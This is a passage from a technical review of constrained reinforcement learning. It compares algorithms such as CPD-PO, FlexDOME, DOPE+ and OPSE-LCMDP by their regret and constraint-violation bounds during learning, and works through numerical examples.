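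Computation is also heavy. The relaxed guarantee uses $R$ of order $H^4/\varepsilon^4$, or 10,000 planning passes before each episode and a billion passes over $10^5$ episodes. The strict version uses $H^6/(\zeta^4\varepsilon^2)$, about 60,000 passes per episode. An implementation could avoid many of these passes, because the estimated model doesn't change between updates and the loop always starts from $\lambda=0$, so rerunning it would produce the same list of policies. Even so, the dual method of Efroni and colleagues needs only one pass per episode.

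The final policy is a mixture of mixtures. To use it, the agent draws one of the $K$ episodes at random, then one of the $R$ policies from that episode's loop, and follows that policy to the end.

The strict guarantee still allows large shortfalls during learning. With $\Delta=0.1$ and constants and logarithms left out, the bound on summed violation is $\sqrt{10^5K}-0.1K$, which peaks at 250,000 after 2.5 million episodes and returns to zero after 10 million. (The strict rate gives 2.5 million because it omits a factor of 4.) The bound allows an average shortfall of 0.1 per episode over the first 2.5 million episodes, provided that later surpluses make up for it.

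### Learning the threshold as well

So far the agent has known $b$. In some applications it has to estimate the threshold too, for example when a power limit depends on a fluctuating supply and only its average matters. Suppose that after each episode the agent sees an independent noisy reading between 0 and $H$ whose mean is $b$. After $k$ episodes, the average reading is within

$$w_k=H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2k}}$$

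of $b$ for all $k$ up to $K$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

An optimistic agent plans with the average reading minus $w_k$. This keeps $\pi^*$ available to the planner and adds at most $2w_k$ to the shortfall in each episode. Over $K$ episodes, these additions total order $H\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. The main term $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{SAH}$, about 32 in the running example. Learning the threshold adds less to the bound than learning the transitions because every episode provides a reading of the same number.

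A cautious agent would add $w_k$ instead, which protects utility but lowers reward at a rate set by the multiplier. Early on, the cautious threshold may also be higher than any policy can reach. With $H=10$, $\zeta=2$, $K=10^5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the agent can be sure of a feasible plan only after about 760 episodes, and it needs some other rule until then. Both calculations assume that the mean stays fixed and that the readings arrive whatever the agent does. If the agent could read the threshold only in certain states, it would also have to explore to find them.

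## Bounds that count every violating episode

A learner can break the constraint in half of all episodes and still have a summed violation of zero. In the one-step example, the threshold is 0.6 and the best feasible policy earns 0.52. A learner could alternate between a policy that takes the risky action with probability 0.6, for a utility of 0.4 and a reward of 0.68, and one that takes it with probability 0.2, for a utility of 0.8 and a reward of 0.36. Over 1,000 episodes, this learner breaks the constraint 500 times. Its regret and summed violation are both zero, because the utility shortfalls and surpluses of 0.2 cancel, as do the reward gains and losses of 0.16. Its positive-part violation is 100, and regret that counts only the positive terms is 80.

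In some applications, a surplus can't make up for an earlier shortfall. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations can do irreversible harm.

### Why primal-dual methods oscillate

Primal-dual methods tend to produce this kind of alternation even when they know the environment exactly. Let $x$ be the probability of the risky action and $z=\log\frac{x}{1-x}$ its log-odds. A method that shifts probability gradually towards the action with the higher priced value then makes the updates

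$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,(0.8-\lambda),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,(x-0.4).$$

At $x=0.4$ and $\lambda=0.8$, the policy is optimal and neither value changes. From any other starting point, both oscillate around these values, like a pendulum swinging past its rest position. When $x$ falls back to 0.4, $\lambda$ is at its highest, so $x$ keeps falling. By the time $\lambda$ has fallen to 0.8, $x$ is at its lowest, so $\lambda$ keeps falling too.

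The distance from the optimum shows that the swings don't die out. Define

$$\Phi=0.4\log\frac{0.4}{x}+0.6\log\frac{0.6}{1-x}+\tfrac12(\lambda-0.8)^2 .$$

The logarithms form the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. An update changes this divergence by about $\eta(x-0.4)(0.8-\lambda)$ and the last term by about $\eta(x-0.4)(\lambda-0.8)$. These changes cancel, leaving only an increase of order $\eta^2$. A learner that starts with $x=0.5$ and $\lambda=0$ therefore keeps swinging between probabilities of roughly 10% and 78%, so its expected utility moves between 0.9 and 0.22. A smaller $\eta$ slows the swings but does not shrink them, as Müller and colleagues also saw in simulations. Over a full cycle, $x$ averages 0.4 and $\lambda$ averages 0.8, so the mixture of all the policies is still good.

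Linear programming avoids the problem because it computes the best occupancy measure from scratch in each episode instead of adjusting the previous policy. In the one-step example, it returns the 40% policy immediately. Efroni and colleagues could therefore bound the positive parts for their linear programmes, but they left open whether a primal-dual method could achieve such a bound with growth slower than $K$. The question matters in practice because most constrained methods that use neural networks are primal-dual.

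### Damping the oscillation

Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer, with a method that adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal L_\tau(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\pi+\lambda\,(V_u^\pi-b)+\tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Big).$$

The entropy $\mathcal H(\pi)$ is the expected total of $-\log\pi_h(a\mid s)$ over an episode, and it is larger for policies that randomise more. The agent maximises $\mathcal L_\tau$ over policies, while the multiplier minimises it, so the entropy term discourages near-deterministic policies and the quadratic term discourages large prices. Together they give the problem a single solution. In the one-step example the updates become

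$$z\leftarrow(1-\eta\tau)\,z+\eta\,(0.8-\lambda),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow(1-\eta\tau)\,\lambda+\eta\,(x-0.4).$$

The factor $1-\eta\tau$ works like friction. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\tau=0.05$, small swings halve about every 1,400 episodes, or slightly more than one cycle.

The friction also changes where the learner settles. Setting the change in $\lambda$ to zero gives $x=0.4+\tau\lambda$, so at $\tau=0.05$ the learner settles at a risky probability of about 0.44, which is 0.04 above the threshold. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this error but weakens the friction, so the learner needs smaller steps and more episodes.

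For general problems, the proof uses the same quantity $\Phi$, with the divergence summed over steps and averaged over the states that the regularised solution visits. With exact values, $\Phi$ shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ per update, down to a floor set by the step size. The current policy's loss in reward and shortfall in utility are each at most $H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi}$ plus the regularisation error. The last policy therefore converges to the optimum, not only the average of all policies. The theorem guarantees an error of $\varepsilon$ after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ updates.

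When the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, it adds optimistic bonuses to the reward, the utility and the entropy term. For this case, Müller and colleagues bound positive-part regret and positive-part violation by a constant times $K^{0.93}$. The constant is polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\zeta$, and the prescribed step size and cap on $\lambda$ depend on $\zeta$.

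The exponent is 13/14 before rounding, and it comes partly from how the proof handles several constraints. To limit the violation of each constraint separately, the proof uses a cap on $\lambda$ that grows as $K^{1/14}$. The bound on an episode's shortfall contains one term proportional to $\tau$ times the cap and another inversely proportional to the cap. With $\tau=K^{-1/7}$, both shrink only as $K^{-1/14}$. Halving the guaranteed average shortfall therefore takes $2^{14}$, or about 16,000, times as many episodes.

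### A price with only two values

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reach the order $\sqrt K$ without any regularisation. Their algorithm, CPD-PO, doesn't adjust the multiplier gradually. After each episode it estimates the current policy's utility optimistically and sets

$$\lambda=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the estimate is at least } b,\\[2pt] (H+1)/\zeta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

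Apart from estimation error, the policy then earns

$$V_r^\pi-\frac{H+1}{\zeta}\big[b-V_u^\pi\big]_+ .$$

No policy's penalized reward can exceed the best reward among feasible policies. A feasible policy incurs no penalty, and an infeasible one can exceed the best feasible reward by at most $\lambda^*\le H/\zeta$ per unit of shortfall, which is less than the penalty per unit. Every episode's loss is therefore at least zero, so a good episode can't cancel the loss from a bad one.

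In the one-step example, the penalty is $2/0.4=5$ per unit of violation. With this penalty, the alternating learner scores $0.68-5\times0.2=-0.32$ in its unsafe episodes, which is 0.84 below the benchmark of 0.52. It still loses 0.16 in each safe episode, so over 1,000 episodes the losses add up to 500 instead of cancelling.

The policy update is now harder, because the penalised reward jumps whenever the policy crosses the threshold. Stradi and colleagues use an existing algorithm by Luo and colleagues for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. It updates the policy state by state, without solving a programme over occupancy measures, and its regret on the penalised reward is of order $\sqrt K$. Individual losses can't be negative, apart from estimation errors that also total order $\sqrt K$, so the sum of their positive parts is at most of order $\sqrt K$ too.

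The penalty exceeds the largest possible multiplier by $1/\zeta$, so each unit of shortfall costs at least $1/\zeta$ in priced reward. That turns the regret bound into a bound on violation. For $M$ constraints, the leading terms are

$$\frac{H^4MS\sqrt{AK}}{\zeta}\ \text{ for regret}\qquad\text{and}\qquad H^4MS\sqrt{AK}\ \text{ for violation.}$$

The theorem has $H^3$, and its state count includes each state once per step, which adds the fourth factor of $H$. The factor $1/\zeta$ cancels in the violation bound, but the algorithm needs $\zeta$ as an input to set the penalty.

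CPD-PO's violation bound grows steeply with the horizon. With $S=20$, $A=5$, $H=10$ and one constraint, the violation term is about $450{,}000\sqrt K$, compared with $4{,}500\sqrt K$ for the linear programmes of Efroni and colleagues. CPD-PO therefore needs 10,000 times as many episodes to guarantee the same average violation, although each episode requires much less computation.

A positive-part bound also limits how many individual policies can fall far short of the constraint. If the average shortfall over all episodes is 0.01 with surpluses ignored, at most 10% of the policies can fall short by 0.1 or more, so a policy drawn at random from the run is probably acceptable on its own. The same average sets no such limit if surpluses can offset shortfalls.

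### Guarantees for the final policy

Engineers usually deploy the policy from the last episode, which could still be one of the bad ones. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a mixture requires storing every intermediate policy, and that the policy drawn for deployment may violate the constraint badly. They study discounted problems and look for a single policy that is good by itself.

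Adding entropy breaks the tie at the optimal price. With an entropy weight of $\tau$, the best probability of the risky action in the one-step example is

$$x=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-0.8)/\tau}},$$

which falls smoothly as $\lambda$ rises. At $\tau=0.05$ it equals 0.4 when $\lambda$ is about 0.82. Gradient descent on $\lambda$ can therefore settle at one price, and the best policy at that price is the answer.

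The number of policy gradient evaluations depends on how accurately the algorithm solves the Lagrangian problem at each $\lambda$. Lu and colleagues prove a rate of $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, if it solves each problem closely, and $1/\varepsilon^5$ if it makes a single policy update per $\lambda$. If it solves the first problem accurately and then makes $n$ updates at each later $\lambda$, the rate is $1/\varepsilon^{2+3/2^n}$, which is $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ for $n=1$ and about $1/\varepsilon^{2.4}$ for $n=3$. Unlike several earlier analyses, this one doesn't require a positive probability of starting an episode in every state, but it does assume a strictly feasible policy. These rates are for computation with exact policy values, so they exclude the episodes needed for exploration.

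*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for exploration. For problems with finitely many states, it reduces the required number of episodes from $1/\varepsilon^{14}$, in the analysis by Müller and colleagues, to $1/\varepsilon^6$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the leading terms are $10^{14}$ and $10^6$.

A rough calculation explains the exponent of 6. If the cap on $\lambda$ stays fixed, an error of $\varepsilon$ requires $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon$ and $\Phi$ of order $\varepsilon^2$. Estimation errors over $K$ episodes add about $\eta\sqrt K$ to $\Phi$, so $\eta$ can be at most $\varepsilon^2/\sqrt K$. The friction needs about $1/(\eta\tau)$ episodes to take effect, which is $\sqrt K/\varepsilon^3$ at the largest allowed $\eta$. This number is at most $K$ once $K$ reaches $1/\varepsilon^6$.

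Tran and colleagues extend the guarantee to large state spaces where known features or a suitable class of functions can describe the values. They assume that a strictly feasible policy exists and that a compact formula for the policy can closely represent each update. Their value estimates are model-free. The guarantee applies only to the policy at the end of training and does not limit violations during training.

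### A safety margin that shrinks

Zuo and colleagues combine convergence of the last policy with a bound on violations during learning. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, adds a margin $m_k$ to the threshold in episode $k$ and lets the margin, the regularisation and the step size all decrease over time. Once the margin is below half of $\zeta$, the shortfall in an episode is at most

$$\Big[H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k}+\frac{4H}{\zeta}\tau_k-m_k\Big]_+ .$$

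If the margin starts large enough and shrinks no faster than the two error terms, this expression eventually stays at or near zero. Both $\tau_k$ and $m_k$ shrink as $k^{-1/6}$, apart from a logarithmic factor in the margin. This margin must cover the errors in each episode, whereas the shrinking margin of Agarwal and colleagues only has to cover their total.

The resulting positive-part violation grows with $K$ only through logarithmic factors. Keeping the margin reduces reward by up to $Hm_k/\zeta$ per episode, which brings positive-part regret to order $K^{5/6}$. The theorem assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists but doesn't require the agent to know one. The agent can also learn the threshold from noisy readings.

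However, the constant in the violation bound is very large. Before the margin falls below $\zeta/2$, the tightened problem may have no feasible policy, and the proof allows a shortfall of $H$ in every episode. The length of this phase grows at least as fast as $H^9$, multiplied by factors that depend on the size of the problem. At $H=10$, that is $10^9$ episodes with the other factors set to 1. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$ in their experiments because the theoretical value was too conservative.

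They also state that after about $1/\varepsilon^4$ updates, the current policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and doesn't violate the constraint. This rate is consistent with a learner whose value estimates are already accurate. In their analysis of learning, the contribution of estimation error shrinks only as $k^{-1/6}$, which suggests that reaching the same accuracy takes about $1/\varepsilon^6$ episodes.

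### Changing rewards and fixed constraints

So far the reward function has stayed the same. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, let an adversary choose new rewards before each episode. The transition probabilities and the distribution of utility stay fixed but unknown. Regret compares the learner with the best single feasible policy in hindsight. The learner must, with high probability, meet the constraint in every episode, which the literature calls a hard constraint. To make this possible from the start, the learner is given a safe baseline policy whose expected utility exceeds the threshold by at least $d$. The largest possible margin, $\zeta$, may be much bigger than $d$, and the learner doesn't know it.

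In each episode the algorithm picks a promising candidate policy and computes a pessimistic estimate $w$ of its utility. If $w$ is below $b$, it plays the baseline with probability

$$y=\frac{b-w}{b+d-w}$$

and the candidate otherwise. With $b=0.6$ and $w=0.4$, the baseline takes a third of the episodes if $d=0.4$ and 95% of them if $d=0.01$. A small margin therefore slows exploration. The guarantee applies to the expected utility before the random draw. When the draw selects the candidate, that policy may itself fall short of the threshold.

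Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a safer baseline. It finds one with a margin of at least $\zeta/2$ within about $1/(d\zeta)$ episodes and uses it from then on. A rough calculation gives the same number up to a constant factor. After $n$ trials of a candidate, the uncertainty about its utility is about $1/\sqrt n$, so the algorithm can safely play it with probability about $d\sqrt n$, and the next trial comes after about $1/(d\sqrt n)$ episodes. Establishing a margin of $\zeta$ takes about $1/\zeta^2$ trials, so the waiting times add up to about $2/(d\zeta)$.

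Total regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\zeta}+\frac{1}{d\,\zeta},$$

and a matching lower bound shows that no safe algorithm can improve on how this depends on $K$, $d$ and $\zeta$, up to logarithms. With a million episodes, $d=0.1$ and $\zeta=2$, the expression is 505. The earlier rate of $\sqrt K/d^2$ gives 100,000. Both figures omit the factors for states, actions and horizon.

A learner without a baseline must incur some violations while it searches for one. Zuo and Stradi list an earlier algorithm, CV-OPS, whose positive-part violation in this setting is at most of order $1/\zeta^4$, however long learning continues. For $\zeta=0.1$, this factor is 10,000.

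### An opponent who changes the dynamics

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) studies an adversary whose actions affect the state. For example, when a car merges into a busy lane, other drivers may respond by blocking it. The next state is a function $f$ of the current state, the agent's action and the adversary's action, plus random noise. The agent maximises its worst-case reward, and its worst-case utility must be at least $b$.

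Adding utility to the reward with a multiplier no longer works here. The opponent that reduces reward most may differ from the one that reduces utility most, but the weighted sum $r+\lambda u$ has only one worst opponent. The algorithm, RHC-UCRL, instead penalizes a policy by a large fixed multiple of its utility shortfall, which is zero when the policy is feasible. CPD-PO's two multipliers create the same kind of penalty.

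RHC-UCRL learns a model of $f$ with error bars. The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated, so that with high probability the true dynamics lie within the error bars everywhere and at all times. It also assumes that small changes in state or action have limited effects on the dynamics, the error bars, the policies, the reward and the utility. The agent plans with favourable dynamics inside the error bars. The algorithm then picks the adversary's policy using unfavourable ones, so the designer must be able to control the adversary during training. The violation bound compares $b$ with the utility the agent gets against this adversary.

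For the positive-part violation, the bound is of order

$$\beta_K^H\,C^H\,H^{1.5}\sqrt{K\,\Gamma_K},$$

where $\beta_K$ scales the error bars, $\Gamma_K$ measures how hard the model is to learn and $C$ depends on how sensitive the system is. Regret has the same form with an extra factor that depends on the penalty. The bound grows more slowly than $K$ only if $\beta_K^H\sqrt{\Gamma_K}$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$. Ganguly and colleagues treat $H$ as a constant, but the bound is exponential in it because a small error in one step can grow in every later step. If all the sensitivity constants equal 1, $C$ is about 6.9 and $C^{10}$ is about 250 million. The theorem is therefore informative only for very short episodes or very stable systems.

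### What these bounds permit early in learning

If a positive-part bound grows more slowly than $K$, the share of seriously unsafe episodes must tend to zero. Müller and colleagues note that under a bound of $CK^\alpha$, at most $CK^\alpha/\varepsilon$ episodes can fall short by $\varepsilon$ or more. Those episodes can all come at the start.

With a rate of $4{,}500\sqrt K$ for the linear programmes and a threshold of 5 in ten-step episodes, the bound would allow zero utility in each of the first 810,000 episodes. It would take 2 billion episodes for the bound to limit shortfalls of 1 or more to 10% of episodes. The bound for CPD-PO would allow zero utility in each of the first 8 billion or so episodes. With the $K^{13/14}$ rate and a constant of 1, the one-step learner could fall short by 0.2 in every episode until $K$ exceeds 6 billion. Actual learners may do far better, but the theorems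 don't guarantee it.

A designer can turn approximate safety in most episodes into strict safety in most episodes by raising the threshold slightly. For a bound of order $K^\alpha$, Müller and colleagues suggest raising it by an amount of order $K^{(\alpha-1)/2}$. Suppose $\alpha=1/2$ and $K=10^8$. Ignoring constants, the increase is 0.01, and at most a million episodes, or 1%, violate the original constraint.

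No algorithm can guarantee safety in every episode without some prior information, because an unsafe action can't be identified until it has been tried. In the one-step example, a learner with no information about which action is safe can choose each with equal probability. Its expected utility is then 0.5, which misses the threshold by 0.1.

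## Zero violation during learning with a known safe policy

In the one-step example, a learner that doesn't know which action is safe can't guarantee an expected utility of 0.6 in its first episode, because any policy's expected utilities in the two possible cases add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or less.

Algorithms that meet the constraint in every episode therefore start with a safe baseline policy. The designer supplies this policy and usually its margin $d$ over the threshold. The policy can be poor at the task. For the wireless sensor, it might transmit very rarely.

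Repeating the baseline is safe but doesn't teach the agent enough, because it may leave many states and actions unexplored, as Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) point out in *DOPE*. The margin lets the agent try other actions. Suppose the expected utility must be at least 0.6, and the agent knows that one action has utility 1 but knows nothing about the other. It can take the unknown action 40% of the time, because the expected utility is still 0.6 even if that action's utility is 0. If the known action had a utility of only 0.61, the limit would be 1.6%.

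### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about utility

In most of these algorithms, the agent runs the baseline until its data show that at least one policy is safe. From then on, it chooses a policy before each episode by solving a linear programme. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely visited state-action pairs, as in the optimistic methods above, but subtracts a penalty from their estimated utility. The chosen policy's penalised utility must be at least $b$. With high probability, its true expected utility is then also at least $b$, although the utility collected in a single episode can still fall below $b$.

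Pessimism lowers expected reward. If the agent is uncertain about utility by 0.1 in the one-step example, it has to plan for a utility of 0.7 instead of 0.6. It can then take the risky action only 30% of the time, and its expected reward drops from 0.52 to 0.44. Four times as much data halves the uncertainty and raises the expected reward to 0.48. Strict feasibility with a simulator involves the same trade-off, but here the agent gives up reward in every episode while it learns.

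The loss in reward depends on the baseline's margin $d$. Suppose the penalised estimate of a policy's utility can be as much as $w$ below the truth. The best feasible policy $\pi^*$ may then appear to have a utility of $b-w$, which disqualifies it. As with the shifted thresholds earlier, mixing in the safer policy solves this. A mixture that follows the baseline with probability $w/d$ qualifies and loses at most $Hw/d$ in reward. In the example, $w/d = 0.1/0.4 = 1/4$, and following "always safe" with that probability and the best policy otherwise gives exactly the 0.44 above.

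To keep exploring, the agent must not underestimate the reward $\pi^*$ could collect. The algorithms therefore enlarge the reward bonus by a factor of order $H/d$ to compensate for the policies that the pessimistic constraint excludes. The same factor appears in the regret bound.

### From known to unknown transitions

*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and has to learn only rewards and utilities. The paper's example is a Mars rover whose movements are predictable but whose surroundings may be hazardous. Because the transition probabilities are known, the occupancy measure of every policy is known exactly, and only the reward and utility coefficients in the linear programme are uncertain.

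Their algorithm, C-UCRL, handles a single run of $T$ steps with a constraint on the long-run average. Block $k$ consists of $h$ steps of the baseline followed by $(k-1)h$ steps of a newly planned policy. With $h=100$, a million steps contain about 141 blocks, and the baseline runs for 1.4% of the steps. Regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, or about 32,000 for a million steps, compared with 1,000 at a rate of $\sqrt T$. The schedule probably explains the exponent. If only the baseline's steps, roughly $\sqrt T$ of them, are sure to keep adding data on the relevant pairs, estimation errors shrink as $T^{-1/4}$ and add up to $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ steps. Zheng and Ratliff leave open how to choose the baseline and how to guarantee that the first linear programme has a solution.

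Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, dropped the assumption of known transitions. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, works in episodes and needs the baseline and its expected utility. After $N$ visits to a state-action pair, it subtracts

$$(1+HS)\sqrt{Z/N}$$

from the estimated utility, where $Z$ is a logarithm. The 1 covers noise in the utility itself. The $HS$ covers the transitions, because each of the $S$ probabilities may be wrong by $\sqrt{Z/N}$ and each such error can change the future total by up to $H$.

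This penalty is very conservative. With $S=20$, $A=5$, $H=10$ and $10^8$ episodes at 95% confidence, $Z$ is about 34, and the penalty for an untried pair is almost 1,200 units of utility, although the true total for an episode never exceeds 10. A plan with one unit of utility to spare must therefore keep its probability of visiting that pair below one in a thousand.

DOPE, the algorithm of Bura and colleagues, has a smaller penalty. It bounds the error in each estimated transition probability $\hat p$ by roughly $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$. With 20 equally likely next states, these bounds add up to about $4.4/\sqrt N$, compared with $20/\sqrt N$ for the cruder bound. In general, the sum grows as $\sqrt S$ instead of $S$.

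In addition to the reward bonus, DOPE lets the planner choose the most favourable transition probabilities within these widths. This remains safe because the penalty covers the difference between any admissible model and the true one. Bura and colleagues attribute their improvement to this double optimism, but Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute it to the smaller penalty. The formulas support the second explanation, since replacing $S$ with $\sqrt S$ in the penalty accounts for the whole improvement in the leading term.

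Yu and colleagues also found a small gap in the proof for DOPE. The proof assumes that the penalty never grows, so that a feasible plan stays feasible. But observing a rare next state can raise the estimated variance, and therefore the penalty. A slightly larger penalty that never grows fixes the proof without changing the rate.

Their algorithm, DOPE+, improves the dependence on the horizon $H$. DOPE allows for a future total that varies by up to $H$ at every step, so the variances along an episode can sum to $H^3$. Yu and colleagues prove that the sum is at most $2H^2$, much as in the simulator analysis. The main coefficient in the penalty changes from $2H$ to $8\sqrt H$, which is smaller only for episodes longer than 16 steps.

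The table compares the four algorithms. The numbers use $S=20$, $A=5$, $H=10$ and $d=1$, and leave out constants and logarithms.

| | Known in advance | Leading term of regret | In numbers | Time on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-UCRL | Transitions, baseline | $T^{3/4}$ | – | About $\sqrt{2hT}$ steps |
| OptPess-LP | Baseline and its utility | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/d$ | $200{,}000\sqrt K$ | 400 million episodes |
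| DOPE | Baseline and its utility | $H^3\sqrt{S^2AK}/d$ | $45{,}000\sqrt K$ | 20 million episodes |
| DOPE+ | Baseline and its utility | $H^{2.5}\sqrt{S^2AK}/d$ | $14{,}000\sqrt K$ | 2 million episodes |

OptCMDP, which allows violations, has a bound of $4{,}500\sqrt K$ for the same sizes. When the margin $d$ is at most 1, halving it doubles the regret of the three episodic algorithms and quadruples how long they run the baseline.

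The regret bound for DOPE+ also has a term, $H^5S^3A/d^2$, that doesn't grow with $K$. It equals 4 billion here, and the leading term exceeds it only after about 80 billion episodes. The penalty in DOPE+ also contains a term of order $\sqrt{HK/A}$ divided by the number of visits. This seems to require a baseline phase whose length grows with $\sqrt K$, although Yu and colleagues state a length that doesn't. The longer phase would leave the regret rate unchanged.

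### Does regret have to depend on the margin?

All three episodic bounds divide $\sqrt K$ by the baseline's margin. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues note in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) that existing safe algorithms share this dependence, and they leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

The earlier lower-bound example with a good action and a fallback suggests that some such factor is unavoidable. If the good action may miss the threshold by about $1/\sqrt K$, $K$ episodes aren't enough to establish reliably whether it does. To be safe either way, the learner has to play the fallback with a probability of about $1/(\zeta\sqrt K)$ in every episode. If the good action meets the threshold, playing the fallback this often loses about $\sqrt K/\zeta$ in total reward. With a million episodes and $\zeta=0.1$, the loss is about 10,000.

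The argument uses $\zeta$, the largest margin of any policy, not the baseline's margin. A baseline with a small margin need not slow learning permanently, since a learner can first search for a safer one, as in the algorithm of Zuo and Stradi.

### When a safe policy exists but nobody knows it

Liu and colleagues also studied a learner that knows only that some policy exceeds the threshold by $d$. This learner can't avoid all violations, but their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, keeps the summed violation below a constant however long learning continues.

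The algorithm raises the threshold in episode $k$ by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$. It estimates both reward and utility optimistically, so only the higher threshold makes it conservative. Early on, that threshold may be too high for any policy to reach. A linear programme would then have no solution, but a primal-dual method always produces a policy. Later surpluses offset the early shortfalls, as in the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues.

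Regret is of the same order as for OptPess-LP. The constant bound on the summed violation depends on how long the increase in the threshold takes to fall to half of $d$. The leading term for that time is $H^4S^3A/d^2$, which is 400 million episodes for the sizes in the table. With the published constants, it is nearly 2 trillion. The proof allows zero utility in every one of these episodes. The guarantee is also weaker than the positive-part bounds that other algorithms achieve without a baseline, because surpluses in some episodes can offset violations in others.

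### Too many states for a linear programme

The linear programmes in OptPess-LP and DOPE have at least $SAH$ unknowns, so they can't be used for very large state spaces. Kitamura and colleagues instead describe each state-action pair by $m$ known features and assume that the environment is linear in them. Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, meets the constraint in every episode with high probability, and its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states.

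Kitamura and colleagues first solve a one-step version, where the main difficulty is running the baseline often enough to give the planner a feasible policy without wasting reward. Earlier one-step methods guaranteed a feasible plan by using the feature vector of a known safe action, but a policy for a longer problem generally doesn't correspond to a single vector. Kitamura and colleagues instead run the baseline only when the uncertainty about its utility exceeds half its margin. Each run reduces that uncertainty, so with $m$ features and a margin of $d$, the number of runs is of order $m^2/d^2$ and grows only logarithmically with $K$. For 20 features and a margin of 0.4, $m^2/d^2$ is 2,500.

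For longer episodes, Kitamura and colleagues replace the linear programme with a family of policies in which a single number, $\lambda$, balances optimism about reward against pessimism about utility. The algorithm finds a suitable $\lambda$ by repeatedly halving an interval, and twenty halvings narrow the interval to about a millionth of its initial length. They report that an earlier method for linear problems, which allowed violations, needed computation of order $K^H$, or $10^{30}$ for $K = 1{,}000$ episodes of $H = 10$ steps.

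The leading term of the linear method's regret bound is $\sqrt{m^5H^8K}/d$, which is about 18 million times $\sqrt K$ when $m=20$, $H=10$ and $d=1$. With five actions, the DOPE+ bound is smaller up to about 25,000 states. But at that size the linear programme for DOPE+ would have some 30 billion unknowns, so a designer might have to use the linear method with far fewer states, even though its regret bound is still larger there.

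### Constraints on every step

The guarantees so far concern the expected total over an episode. A step-wise constraint, which some papers call instantaneous, sets a minimum for the mean utility of every action the agent takes. Suppose a policy has a utility of 0.8 at one step of a ten-step episode and 1 at the others. Its total of 9.8 satisfies an episode threshold of 9, but the step with a utility of 0.8 violates a step-wise threshold of 0.9.

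Randomising doesn't help with a step-wise constraint. In the one-step example, a threshold of 0.6 on each action rules out the risky action, and the best reward falls from 0.52 to 0.2. Kitamura and colleagues note that a drone can tolerate a short period of high energy use but not an empty battery, so a limit on every step would be needlessly strict for a drone. A step-wise constraint suits cases where a single bad decision does the harm, though it constrains only mean utility, so an unlucky outcome is still possible.

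*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) describes the safe actions by working backwards. At the last step, an action is safe if its mean utility meets the threshold. At earlier steps, the action must meet the threshold and every state it could lead to, however unlikely, must offer a safe action. Once an agent knows which actions are safe, it can solve the rest as an ordinary decision problem by backward induction.

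Their algorithm, SVAE, assumes that a safe policy exists but not that the agent knows one. It treats an action as possibly safe until the data rule it out, either because its utility is too low or because it has led to a state with no safe action left. Within the remaining actions it plans optimistically, with smaller bonuses where outcomes vary less. Violations do occur during learning. Their total over all steps, with no offsetting, is at most of order

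$$H\sqrt{SAK}+S^2AH^2,$$

or $100\sqrt K+200{,}000$ for the sizes in the table.

The constraint can also make learning easier. If the safe actions avoid the random parts of the environment, the total reward under any safe policy varies little, and the agent needs less data to compare policies. When rewards and transitions are deterministic under all safe policies, regret grows only logarithmically (up to powers of the logarithm) for a fixed problem. Ruling out unsafe actions adds a separate term to the regret, which is large when actions miss the threshold narrowly or lead to dead ends only rarely. Zuo and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that regret must depend on both the variance and the difficulty of ruling out actions.

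An agent that knows some safe actions can satisfy step-wise constraints throughout learning. For linear problems, Kitamura and colleagues list a regret bound of $\sqrt{m^3H^4K}/d$ by Roknilamouki and colleagues. For $m=20$ and $H=10$, this is 2,000 times smaller than Kitamura and colleagues' own bound, but the two bounds apply to different problems because the comparison policy in the step-wise case has to meet a stricter condition.

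### Where the baseline comes from, and what if its margin is wrong

Assuming a safe baseline is plausible when a cautious controller already runs the system, but much less plausible for a new task. In their simulations, Bura and colleagues obtained their baselines by solving the true CMDP with 20% of the real cost budget, which a learner couldn't do. They also describe an earlier approach, AlwaysSafe, that can construct a baseline when the part of the environment relevant to safety separates from the rest. This requires knowing the environment's structure instead of a safe policy.

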